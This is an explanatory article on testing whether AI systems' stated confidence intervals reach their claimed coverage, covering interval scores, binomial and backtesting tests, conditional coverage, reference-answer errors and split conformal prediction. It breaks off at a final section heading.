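# Do the Confidence Intervals Stated by AI Systems Contain the Truth as Often as They Claim?

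## What a stated interval claims

An interval estimate is a range for an unknown number together with a percentage, such as 40 to 55 million at 90%. Weather centres issue these estimates for temperature and rainfall, epidemiologists issue them for the course of an outbreak, and AI systems now produce them too. Some systems compute the range from data. A language model can also write a range as text when a user asks for one, which is called a *verbalized interval*. In both cases, the percentage is a claim about how often such ranges contain the true value. About nine in ten of a system's 90% intervals should contain it, and anyone who later learns the true values can count how many do.

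In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave AI agents datasets that a program had generated from known causes and effects, so the graders knew the exact answers. In one task, the agent had to estimate the average effect of one variable on another and give a 95% interval. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 put the effect at about −0.017, called it "essentially null", and gave an interval from about −0.048 to 0.013. The true effect was −0.121, well outside that interval. The dataset recorded some variables mostly through noisy measurements, which made the relationship Fable was estimating look weaker than it was.

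The 95% is the interval's *nominal level*: the share of such intervals that, according to whoever issues them, contain the truth. Statisticians write it 1 − α, so α is the share of misses that the claim leaves room for, here one in twenty. One miss therefore refutes nothing. (Seven other leading models missed the same value on all three of their attempts, but that is still one question with one trap in it.)

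A range stated without a confidence level makes no claim about how often such ranges contain the truth. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) reproduces an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that puts the population of greater Montreal in 2027 at 4.76 million, with a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. If the true figure turns out to be 5 million, the range will have missed, but nobody can say how likely a miss was supposed to be.

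### Three kinds of interval, one count

A *prediction interval* is a range for an outcome that usually hasn't been observed yet. Qin and Andriushchenko asked models for 90% prediction intervals on questions such as how far silver supply would fall short of demand in 2025.

A *confidence interval* is a range for a quantity that stays fixed while the data vary, such as the effect built into a CausalDS dataset. Its level describes a procedure. In the standard definition, which Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, sets out, a rule turns the data X into two endpoints L(X) and U(X), and for every possible value θ of the fixed quantity

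P( L(X) ≤ θ ≤ U(X) ) = 1 − α.

The probability comes from the sampling. The endpoints change from sample to sample but θ is fixed, and a 95% interval contains θ in 95% of samples.

A *credible interval* expresses a degree of belief. Its owner, given everything they know, puts 95% probability on the value lying inside.

Other things equal, an interval for the result a trial will report has to be wider than an interval for the underlying effect, because it must also account for sampling noise. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models forecast the results that economists' trials would report, and told them to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and sampling noise.

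People who work with language models use the terms "confidence interval" and "credible interval" loosely. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) prompts for a "confidence interval" but acknowledges in an appendix that the result is really a credible interval, since it reflects the model's own belief. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) sets out to collect credible intervals, but one of its sample prompts asks for a "confidence interval" on the percentage of people from Germany who are extremely conscientious.

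The mix-up does less harm than it might, because all three kinds of interval can be tested by counting how many contain the true value. If each of n intervals has a chance of 1 − α of containing it, the expected number of hits is n(1 − α), whatever the intervals are about. This holds even if hits tend to cluster, though the count then varies more. For prediction intervals, that chance is what the level means. For confidence intervals, the equation above holds at every θ, so it still holds when θ changes from one problem to the next. For credible intervals, the chance is only a degree of belief, and the count tests whether that belief matches how often the intervals contain the true value. A forecaster who is 90% sure of each of 1,000 intervals expects about 900 hits. If there are only 600, other people should stop taking the forecaster's "90% sure" at face value.

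Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals, objected to applying the confidence level to any single interval. He held that once the endpoints are actual numbers, the interval either covers θ or doesn't, and no probability other than 0 or 1 applies. Lee replies by asking what probability a person should report if the report will be scored. Under any scoring rule that rewards honesty, the best constant answer is 1 − α, and both 0 and 1 do worse. The answer should change only when the interval itself provides information about whether it contains θ. For example, a range from minus infinity to plus infinity certainly contains θ, so the forecast should be 1. This seems the right reading for anyone who has to act on one interval at a time. It also means that a single interval's 95% comes from the group it belongs to, so the choice of group matters.

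### Coverage, and what it averages over

*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value. In a finite test, *empirical coverage* is the fraction of cases in which the true value lies between the interval's lower and upper ends. Coverage below the nominal level is *undercoverage*, and it shows that the intervals are too narrow or badly placed. A significance test can assess how large a shortfall could arise by chance. Coverage above the nominal level is a milder fault, since the intervals are wider than they need to be.

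*Marginal coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the truth across all cases. *Conditional coverage* is the share within a given kind of case. Suppose a hospital's system issues 1,000 intervals at the 90% level. The intervals contain the truth for 780 of 800 routine patients (97.5%) but only 120 of 200 patients with a rare disease (60%). Marginal coverage is 900 in 1,000, as claimed, but the intervals would badly mislead a doctor who treats the rare disease.

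Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, regard the marginal check as a minimum requirement because errors in different circumstances can cancel. The usual remedy is to group the cases by period, region or interval length, and count how often the intervals contain the truth in each group. Allen and colleagues also define a stricter standard, which groups cases by the interval itself. Among all the cases where a system gives a particular interval, the truth should fall below it with probability α/2 and above it with the same probability. They accept that this standard generally can't be checked directly from data.

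*Sharpness* is how narrow the intervals are. At equal coverage, narrower intervals are more informative. Because a width of 10 is large for a percentage but small for a salary, Hobor and colleagues divide the width by the size of the point estimate. They call the result relative sharpness, although a higher figure means a wider interval.

### How to game coverage

A system can achieve its stated coverage without using any data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a work on methods that set interval widths from past errors, describes a trivial rule that returns every possible value with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. At the 90% level, the rule returns the full range nine times in ten on average, so its coverage is exactly 90%. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) describes a "trivial predictor" that does this without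 randomness. It returns infinite and empty ranges on a fixed schedule, with nine infinite ranges for each empty one at the 90% level, so the coverage error returns to zero at the end of each cycle. This predictor serves as a baseline for checking coverage metrics.

Sorting the cases by the range the system gave exposes the trick, because the infinite ranges always contain the true value and the empty ones never do. Sorting by kind of case does not expose it, because the choice between an infinite and an empty range is random and unrelated to the case. Patients with the rare disease therefore get 90% coverage, like everyone else. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) makes this point about the same rule and calls the resulting interval "meaningless".

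Vendors are unlikely to ship such an extreme system, but a model could plausibly reach its stated coverage overall by giving ranges that are too wide on simple questions and too narrow on hard ones. A test of intervals therefore needs a measure that penalizes width as well as misses.

### The interval score

The usual measure is the *interval score*, or Winkler score, after a 1972 paper by Robert Winkler. For an interval from l to u,

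score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the interval).

The distance is zero when the truth lies inside the interval. Lower scores are better. The multiplier 2/α is 10 for an 80% interval, 20 for a 90% interval and 40 for a 95% interval, so a miss of the same size adds more to the score when the stated confidence level is higher. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasts, calls the two faults that the score penalizes "cowardice" (wide intervals) and "recklessness" (tight intervals that miss).

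Fable's interval was 0.061 wide and missed by 0.073, so its score is 0.061 + 40 × 0.073, or about 2.98. If Fable had extended the lower end to −0.121, the score would have been 0.134.

The example below compares two systems on three questions from QuantSightBench, using the real answers and invented 90% intervals for each system.

| Question | Truth | System A | A's score | System B | B's score |
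|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver supply deficit in 2025, million ounces | 117.6 | 110 to 125 | 15 | 80 to 160 | 80 |
| Annual climate finance commitment to developing countries by 2035, billion dollars | 300 | 290 to 310 | 20 | 250 to 350 | 100 |
| Deaths confirmed by October 2025 in the crash of Air India Flight 171 | 260 | 240 to 250 | 10 + 20 × 10 = 210 | 230 to 280 | 50 |
| Total | | | 245 | | 230 |

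B wins, although its intervals are about five times as wide in total, because A's one miss adds 200 to A's total. The margin is small enough that A would have won, with a total of 226, if its last interval had extended to 251 instead of 250.

The totals add ounces to dollars to deaths, which is hard to defend, and in a larger set of questions, those with the biggest numbers would dominate the total. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the endpoints and of the truth before scoring, so that the score depends on ratios instead of differences. This reverses the order of A and B, which now total 1.02 and 1.23 (in natural logarithms), mostly because the top of B's range for silver is twice the bottom. Interval scores are comparable only between systems that answered the same questions and were scored on the same scale.

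The score's main advantage is that forecasters cannot expect to improve it by misreporting their beliefs. Raising the lower end of a 90% interval by a small step reduces the width by that step, but adds a penalty of 20 times the step whenever the truth lies below the interval. If the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of that, the expected penalty grows by twice the reduction in width, so the lower end should come down. At a 1% chance, it grows by only a fifth of the reduction, and the end should go up. The two effects balance at 5%. By the same reasoning, the upper end should be where 5% of the probability lies above it. The interval with the lowest expected score therefore runs from the forecaster's 5th percentile to the 95th, and contains 90% of the forecaster's probability.

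In general, the best endpoints are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 *quantiles*, the values with those shares of the probability below them. Epstein and colleagues prove this with a calculus version of the same balancing argument. Allen and colleagues split the score into two penalties, one for each endpoint, and each penalty is lowest on average at its own quantile. Statisticians call a score *proper* if honest reporting minimises its expected value. Taking logarithms keeps the score proper because it does not change which value sits at the 5th percentile. Two proper scores can still rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently, as they did with A and B.

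Confidence intervals can be scored the same way. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) uses this score to compare formulas for estimating a fixed proportion. Infinite intervals need separate treatment because a single one makes the average score infinite. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) scores only the finite intervals and reports the fraction that are infinite.

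### A range is not a probability of being right

Much research on the confidence of language models studies single answers, each with a stated probability of being correct, rather than intervals. The usual standard, which *CALIBER* (2026) adopts, is that among answers with stated confidence p, a share p should be correct. The answer comes first and the percentage varies, so a tester has to sort answers into bins, such as around 70% or around 80%, and compare each bin's stated confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. For an interval, the percentage is fixed in advance and the range varies, so a tester can count all 90% intervals together.

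Papers also use the word "coverage" to mean different things. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), it means the share of questions that a system answers itself. A model picks an option on a multiple-choice question and states a confidence out of 100, and the system passes the question to a human if the confidence, after a correction, is too low.

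A probability stated for a single number also doesn't account for how close that number is to the truth. If a model is 70% sure of "300 billion dollars", its answer is equally wrong whether the true figure is 301 billion or 900 billion. The chance of being exactly right about a quantity on a continuous scale is close to zero, so the useful information is how far off the answer might be.

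## Testing a coverage claim with a finite number of cases

A tester who knows the true values can mark each interval as a hit or a miss. If the claim is true and the cases are independent, the number of hits in n intervals follows the binomial distribution:

P(k hits) = C(n, k) × (1 − α)^k × α^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n intervals are the hits. To test for undercoverage, the tester adds up these probabilities from zero hits to the number that actually occurred. The sum is the chance that a system with exactly its nominal coverage would do this badly or worse.

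If a system's true coverage is exactly 90%, the probability of 84 or fewer hits in 100 intervals is 4.0%. The probability is lower if true coverage is above 90%, so 4% is the maximum under the claim that coverage is at least 90%. The claim fails under the usual convention of rejecting below 5%, but one more hit would have raised the probability to 7%. The 4% means that about one accurate system in 25 would do this badly by chance, not that the claim has a 4% chance of being true. In a benchmark of 50 accurate systems, about two would be expected to do this badly.

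### How many cases a test needs

A test can also let a faulty system through. If the true coverage is 85%, 100 cases produce 84 or fewer hits only about 43% of the time, so the system would pass more often than not. Statisticians call the chance of catching a fault of a given size the test's *power*, and 80% is a common target. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of cases is roughly

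n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²,

where p₀ is the nominal level and p₁ is the lower coverage that the test should catch. Telling 85% from 90% takes about 250 cases. Telling 98% from 99% takes about 800, because the gap is only one percentage point. The formula relies on a normal approximation, and an exact binomial test needs somewhat more cases because its cutoff has to be a whole number of misses. With only 30 cases, the true coverage of a "90%" system has to be close to 70% before the test has an 80% chance of catching it.

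Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence of good coverage. Someone who wants positive evidence has to turn the test around and ask how likely the observed hits would be if the coverage were too low. At 90% coverage, the chance of 29 hits in a row is 0.9 to the power 29, or 4.7%, and at any lower coverage it is smaller. So 29 cases without a miss support "at least 90%" at 95% confidence. Supporting "at least 99%" takes 299. A few misses are tolerable if the test is larger:

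| Misses | Cases needed for "at least 90%" | Cases needed for "at least 99%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The tester has to fix the number of cases in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until they get 29 hits in a row will eventually succeed, whatever the coverage.

### A range for the coverage itself

A hit rate is an estimate, so it needs its own confidence interval, and some popular methods produce intervals that contain the true rate much less often than they claim. The *Wilson interval* contains every coverage rate that a two-sided normal-approximation test would not reject, given the observed hits. For 84 hits in 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 75.6% to 89.9%, just short of the claimed 90%. The *bootstrap* draws many new samples of 100, with replacement, from the 100 observed hits and misses, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting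 hit rates as the interval.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared these and other methods in simulations of small AI evaluations. The pass/fail simulations apply directly to hits and misses. They used twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination of pass rate and sample size. At a nominal 95%, Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.3% of the time overall and 95.6% with 15 cases. Intervals from the basic bootstrap contained it 82.5% of the time overall, 69.4% with 15 cases, and 91.4% with 100. The lowest coverage for any combination was 90.8% for Wilson and 16.6% for the bootstrap.

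The bootstrap does worst when misses are rare, because it can only resample cases already in the sample. After 29 hits in 29 cases, every resample is also 29 out of 29, so the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 88% to 100%. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the bootstrap did better than in the simulations, with 91.0% coverage overall against Wilson's 95.8%. The simulations are probably more relevant to testing intervals that claim 95% or 99% coverage, because a hit rate that high is close to 100%, where the bootstrap is least reliable.

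When two systems answer the same questions, their hits and misses tend to coincide, so comparing them requires a different interval. For the difference between their hit rates, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price, whose coverage was at least 90% in every simulated setting. No bootstrap variant reached 95% coverage on paired pass/fail data, even with 100 cases.

### Cases that share a cause

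All these figures assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Benchmarks often break this assumption by taking many questions from one source. Suppose a test contains 860 questions about the results of 20 studies, 43 for each study. A single error about what a study measured may cause a model to miss most of the 43 questions about it, so those misses are closer to one independent mistake than to 43.

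If any two questions from the same study have a correlation of ρ between their outcomes (hit or miss), and each study supplies m questions, the variance of the overall hit rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With m = 43 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 9.4, so the 860 questions are equivalent to 860 / 9.4, or about 91, independent ones. This widens the margin of error around a 90% hit rate from about 2 percentage points to about 6. If the model's hit rate is 86%, a tester who treats the questions as independent will calculate the chance of a rate that low as roughly one in ten thousand. With 91 effective cases, the chance is about 10%, which is too high to reject the claim.

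Writing more questions about the same 20 studies hardly helps. Even with unlimited questions, the effective number can't exceed 20 / 0.2, or 100. Spreading the 860 questions over 430 studies would raise the effective number to about 717.

The correlation is rarely available in advance, but a tester can estimate it, or compute one hit rate per study and see how much the 20 rates vary. Resampling whole groups is another option. Xi, Moallemi and colleagues (2026), in *Volatility in Prediction Markets*, did this with intervals for prices on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. They resampled by event in one of their checks, since contracts on the same event may share shocks. That is reasonable with a large number of events. With 20 studies, resampling would likely run into the same small-sample trouble as the ordinary bootstrap. (If a system sets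 its widths from a sample of past cases, its true coverage also depends on which sample it got, and more test cases do not remove that variation.)

### Intervals issued over time

The standard tests for a series of daily or hourly intervals come from banking. A bank's *value-at-risk* is the loss it expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. This is the limit of a one-sided interval, and a day with a larger loss is a miss.

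Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test of the miss rate, which Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, sets out. With I misses in T periods and an observed miss rate of α̂ = I/T, the statistic is

2 × [ (T − I) × ln((1 − α̂)/(1 − α)) + I × ln(α̂/α) ].

Kupiec's statistic is zero when the observed miss rate equals α and grows as the rate moves away from α in either direction. In a long series, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time for an accurate system. For 84 hits in 100 at the 90% level, it is 3.45, so Kupiec's test does not reject the claim, although the earlier test did. The results differ because Kupiec's test can also reject a claim for too few misses, so it requires stronger evidence to reject one for too many. Both results are valid, but a tester should decide before looking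 at the data whether overcoverage counts as a failure.

Kupiec's test is weak when misses are rare. Campbell cites Kupiec's example of a bank whose losses exceed its "1%" level on 3% of days. One year of daily data gives a 65% chance of detecting this, and two years give roughly 90%. The formula also takes the logarithm of zero if there are no misses, which happens to an accurate 1% model in about 8% of years. Campbell suggests a simpler statistic in that case, the gap between the observed and nominal miss rates divided by its standard error.

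A system can pass Kupiec's test with misses that all come together. Suppose a system issues 250 daily intervals at the 90% level and misses on 25 days. Kupiec's statistic is exactly zero. But the misses may be concentrated in a few turbulent weeks, when the intervals should have widened and didn't. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test looks for this by sorting each day according to what happened the day before:

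| | Hit | Miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day after a hit | 209 | 15 | 6.7% |
| Day after a miss | 15 | 10 | 40% |

If the misses were independent, the two miss rates would differ only by chance. *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* gives the statistic in full, with n₀₁ as the number of hits followed by a miss, n₁₁ as the number of misses followed by a miss, and so on:

−2 × ln [ (1 − π)^(n₀₀ + n₁₀) × π^(n₀₁ + n₁₁) / ( (1 − π₀)^n₀₀ × π₀^n₀₁ × (1 − π₁)^n₁₀ × π₁^n₁₁ ) ].

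Here π₀ and π₁ are the miss rates after a hit and after a miss, and π is the overall miss rate. The cutoff is again 3.84, and the example's statistic is 18.6. Adding Kupiec's statistic to this one gives a joint test of both properties, with a cutoff of 5.99. *Markov Switch Smooth Transition HYGARCH Model* (2018) derives the joint test.

As *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022) points out, Christoffersen's test measures dependence only between consecutive days. A system could pass even if each miss made another more likely two days later, as long as the miss had no effect on the next day. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) describes a broader check by Engle and Manganelli, which uses regression to test whether earlier misses, or the forecasts themselves, help predict the next miss.

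Pooling many short series can also make misses look clustered when they aren't. Xi and colleagues tested 95% intervals for the next hour's price across tens of thousands of Kalshi contracts. For one standard model, the miss rate was 0.7% after a hit and 7.4% after a miss, which looks like severe clustering, but there was essentially none within individual contracts. The pooled rates differed mostly because some contracts had more misses than others, and an interval that followed a miss was more likely to come from one of those contracts. Xi and colleagues therefore counted back-to-back misses within each contract and subtracted the number expected if that contract's misses were placed at random.

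The same model's coverage depended on how the cases were weighted. Its intervals contained the next price in 99% of hours, but coverage was 95.2% when Xi and colleagues weighted the hours by trading volume. Coverage was close to the nominal level only when trading was heavy.

### Looking for the cases where coverage fails

Misses can also cluster by kind of case. The simplest check is to compute a hit rate for each group, but small groups provide little evidence. In a group of 20 patients, a 90% claim fails the binomial test only if there are at least five misses. If the group's true coverage is 80%, that happens about 37% of the time. Testing many groups, however, makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent groups, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 64%.

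Researchers often average the absolute gap between each group's hit rate and the nominal level. Chance inflates this average. Even if true coverage is exactly the nominal 90% in every group, the expected gap with 20 cases per group is about 5 percentage points. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, criticise the measure for needing many cases per group and note that results depend heavily on how the tester chooses the groups. A fault that affects only older patients with kidney disease may go undetected if the tester groups cases by age alone, but adding features multiplies the number of groups, and ten yes/no features already make 1,024 combinations.

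Braun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict which intervals will miss the true value. The tester records each case's features and whether its interval contained the true value, trains the classifier on some of the cases, and uses it to estimate the probability of coverage for the others. If conditional coverage is correct, no classifier can beat a constant prediction of 1 − α on average under a proper score. If a classifier reliably does better, it has identified cases where coverage differs from 1 − α.

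In the earlier hospital example, coverage was 97.5% for 800 routine patients and 60% for 200 with a rare disease. Always predicting 90% gives an average squared error of 0.0900 per patient, while a classifier that has learned the two true rates gives 0.0675. The difference, 0.0225, equals the average squared gap between each patient's true coverage and 90%. A different scoring rule gives the average absolute gap, 12 percentage points.

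An imperfect classifier finds only part of the gap, so its expected result is a lower bound on the fault. A result near zero may mean that coverage is even, but it may also mean that the classifier was too weak, there were too few cases, or the data lacked the relevant feature. If nobody recorded the disease, a classifier can detect it only through features correlated with it. The estimate also varies by chance, so a small positive value from a small test is weak evidence of a fault.

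Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a model to predict hits, but they separate undercoverage from overcoverage. The hospital's 12 points split into 6 for undercoverage among patients with the rare disease and 6 for overcoverage among routine patients, whose intervals are wider than necessary. This split is more useful to a doctor than a single total. However, the method treats the model's estimated hit rates as the true rates, so noise in the estimates can look like uneven coverage. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the hit rate for each case can be as hard as learning the full distribution of outcomes.

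A third approach needs no features at all. Allen and colleagues split the average interval score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

*Uncertainty* is the best score a forecaster could get by giving the same interval for every case. *Miscalibration* is how much the score would improve if the forecaster replaced each interval with the correct quantiles for the cases that received it. *Discrimination* is how much better those corrected intervals score than the best single interval. Since most intervals occur only once, Allen and colleagues estimate the correct quantiles with a regression that assumes they rise as the stated ends of the intervals rise.

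Consider a forecaster of daily temperature errors, where half the days are calm, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and half are stormy, with a standard deviation of 3. The errors are normal and centred on zero. Two systems give 90% intervals:

| | Intervals | Coverage, calm / stormy | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | ±1.64 when calm, ±4.93 when stormy | 90% / 90% | 10.53 | 2.28 | 0 | 8.25 |
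| System B | ±3.85 every day | almost 100% / 80% | 10.53 | 0 | 0 | 10.53 |

System B misses on one stormy day in five, but its miscalibration is zero because the decomposition sorts cases only by the interval they received, and all of B's cases received the same one. B's fault appears only as a lack of discrimination, which could equally mean that nothing in the data distinguished the days. The regression adds another limitation. Allen and colleagues note that passing their version of the check does not guarantee correct coverage for each interval. The decomposition works best for finding systems whose narrow intervals are too narrow and whose wide ones are too wide. A tester who wants to find groups the system neglects, such as stormy days, needs data on the features that define them.

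### Refused and invalid answers

Language models do not always return a usable interval. They may decline to answer, give a single number, or put the lower bound above the upper bound. Dropping these cases changes which questions the test covers, and models may well refuse hard questions more often.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions and gives valid 90% intervals for 900, of which 810 contain the true value. Its coverage is exactly 90% on the questions it answered. Over the full set, coverage would be 81% if it would have missed all of the other 100 and 91% if it would have hit them all. The gap between these extremes is always ten points when a tenth of the answers are missing, and a larger test with the same refusal rate doesn't narrow it.

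Whether unanswered questions matter depends on the claim. A user who sees only the issued intervals may care only about those, in which case 90% is the right figure, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison with a model that answered everything. Scoring both models only on questions they both answered puts them on equal terms, but those questions are probably easier. The tester can also replace each missing answer with a fixed fallback range, such as the range of past values, and score that. The fallback is arbitrary, so the tester should choose it in advance. In every case, the tester should report the number of missing answers alongside the hit rate.

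Forecasts have a related problem, because some outcomes arrive later than others. If a model forecasts how long projects will take, the short ones finish first. An early test will therefore overstate the coverage of ranges that are too low.

### Errors in the reference answers

The supposed true values can also be wrong. If a share e of the reference answers is wrong, and a share h of those wrong values happens to fall inside the intervals, then

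observed coverage = (1 − e) × true coverage + e × h,

provided that the errors are unrelated to whether the interval was a hit. With 5% of the references wrong and none of the wrong values inside, a system with 90% coverage appears to have 85.5%. A test with 250 cases, which is large enough to detect a five-point shortfall, will often reject this accurate system. At the 99% level, an error rate of just 1% roughly doubles the apparent miss rate. More cases make this worse, since they increase confidence in the wrong figure.

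Errors in the reference answers can also hide undercoverage. If a wrong figure is widespread online, a model may have learned the same figure that the tester uses as the truth, and its interval will count as a hit.

Testers tend to recheck the misses, because those look suspicious. This corrects false misses but leaves false hits in place, so the hit rate can only go up. Rechecking a random sample avoids the problem. Suppose the unchecked reference answers give a hit rate of 86% over 1,000 cases. Staff then verify the answers for 100 randomly chosen cases and find 90 hits, where the unchecked answers had given 87. The unchecked answers therefore understate the hit rate by an estimated 3 points, and the corrected rate is 89%.

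This is the basic form of *prediction-powered inference*, which Arawjo applies to evaluations graded by a language model. The correction also suits tests in which a language model extracts the reference answers from documents. It is needed even when the model agrees closely with human graders, because in Arawjo's simulations with yes/no grades, higher agreement reduced the number of false findings but did not eliminate them. The correction depends on choosing the checked cases at random, and Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels.

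## What conformal prediction proves

The tests in the previous section can show that intervals are too narrow, but not how wide they should be. Conformal prediction sets the width from a model's errors on past cases, called calibration cases, and has been proven to give marginal coverage of at least the nominal level. The proof holds for any model and any data distribution, assuming only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability.

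Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* traces it to a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, and traces *split conformal prediction*, the version people use most, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, links part of the idea to a 1941 result by Samuel Wilks. If someone sorts a sample, the share of the population that lies between two of the sorted values varies from sample to sample, but the distribution of that share depends only on the two ranks and the sample size.

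### Split conformal prediction, step by step

1. Divide the cases with known answers into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit a model to the training set.
3. Use the model to predict each calibration case, and record the absolute error.
4. Sort the n errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean "round up".
5. For each new case, give the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

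Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how long operations will take, and 19 past operations that the model has not seen. Its errors on them, in minutes and sorted, are

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 20, 22, 26, 31, 48.

For 90% intervals, k = ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 31 minutes. If the model predicts 120 minutes for the next operation, the interval is 89 to 151 minutes.

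The formula uses n + 1 instead of n because the new case is ranked along with the n calibration cases. With 20 calibration cases and a 90% target, using n would mean taking the 18th smallest error, and coverage would be only 18/21, or 85.7%. Using n + 1 means taking the 19th, which gives coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let S be the new operation's error, which is not yet known, and suppose that no two errors are equal. The interval contains the true duration exactly when S is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error. That happens exactly when S is among the k smallest of all n + 1 errors, counting S.

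Exchangeability enters at the next step, and only there. If all orders of the n + 1 cases are equally likely, S is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so

P(the interval contains the truth) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example, this is 18/20, exactly 90%. Rounding k up adds less than one rank, so coverage is less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when no errors are tied. Ties can raise coverage above this limit, but it is still at least 1 − α.

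The argument holds even if the model is bad. If the hospital's model predicted 120 minutes for every operation, the calibration errors would be large and the intervals wide, but they would still have 90% coverage. Hulsman points out that the training cases don't even have to come from the same population as the rest, so the hospital could buy a model trained elsewhere and calibrate it on its own patients.

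Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. But the way people use the calibration set can ruin the argument even when the data are fine. If the model has trained on the calibration cases, its errors on them will tend to be smaller than its error on a new case, so S will tend to rank high. A subtler mistake appears as an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Someone has two models, picks the one with the smaller errors on the calibration set, and then uses the same errors to set the width. The choice favours whichever model happened to do well on those particular cases, and the guarantee no longer applies. (The world can also change between calibration and use, which is the subject of the next section.)

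Holding back calibration cases leaves fewer for training, and *full conformal prediction* avoids this by not splitting the data. For every value the new outcome might take, it adds the new case with that value to the data, refits the model, and keeps the value if the new case's error is not unusually large. The rank argument still works because the model treats all n + 1 cases alike, but the method requires a new fit for every candidate value.

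*On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (Das, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2026) derives the split of data between training and calibration that gives the shortest intervals. The best split depends on the type of model, because some models gain more from extra training data than others. According to the paper, most current practice uses fixed or random proportions without a principled reason.

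### Letting the width vary

Using plus or minus 31 minutes for every operation leaves out what the hospital knows about which operations are harder to predict. A hernia repair may reliably take about an hour, while a complicated cancer operation could take three hours or six. A constant width will be too wide for the hernia repair and too narrow for the cancer operation, even if the intervals contain the actual time for 90% of operations overall.

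The rank argument works with any *score*, not just a plain distance, as long as the formula is fixed before calibration and larger values mean a worse fit. One option is to divide each error by the model's estimate of how noisy that kind of case is, which makes the final interval wider for noisier cases.

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from a model that already gives intervals. *Quantile regression* estimates a percentile of the outcome for each input, using a lopsided penalty. For the 95th percentile, an outcome above the estimate costs 19 times as much as one the same distance below it. Fitting the 5th and 95th percentiles gives a lower end L and an upper end U for every case. These may not have 90% coverage on new data, and Romano and colleagues found that intervals from neural networks could fall well short. They therefore calibrate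 the intervals with the score

max(L − y, y − U),

where y is the true value. The score is positive if y is outside the interval, and equals the distance to the nearer end. If y is inside, the score is negative (or zero at an end), and shows how much the interval could have shrunk on both sides without losing y. The rest is the same as before. The k-th smallest score, q, gives the final interval from L − q to U + q.

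Suppose the model gives an interval of 50 to 70 minutes for a hernia repair. The score is 10 if the operation takes 80 minutes and −5 if it takes 65. If q is 8, the same interval for the next hernia repair becomes 42 to 78 minutes, and an interval of 150 to 330 minutes for a cancer operation becomes 142 to 338. If q is −8, the intervals shrink to 58 to 62 and 158 to 322.

Romano and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with uneven noise and some outliers, aiming for 90% coverage. All three achieved coverage between 91% and 92%. The constant-width intervals were 2.91 wide, those scaled by estimated noise averaged 2.86, and those from conformalized quantile regression averaged 1.99. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) found that Romano and colleagues' version typically gave tighter intervals than a rival method that also combines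 quantile regression with conformal prediction.

However, the variation in width comes entirely from the quantile model. Calibration extends both ends of every interval by the same q. If the model's intervals are right for hernia repairs and an hour too short for cancer operations, no single q corrects both. Marginal coverage will still be 90%, but the intervals will miss too often for cancer operations.

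With the standard version, the misses can also fall unevenly between the two ends of the interval. A hospital may care much more about operations that overrun than about those that finish early. Romano and colleagues give a variant that limits the misses on each side by calibrating the two ends separately, for example to 5% above and 5% below.

### One calibration set at a time

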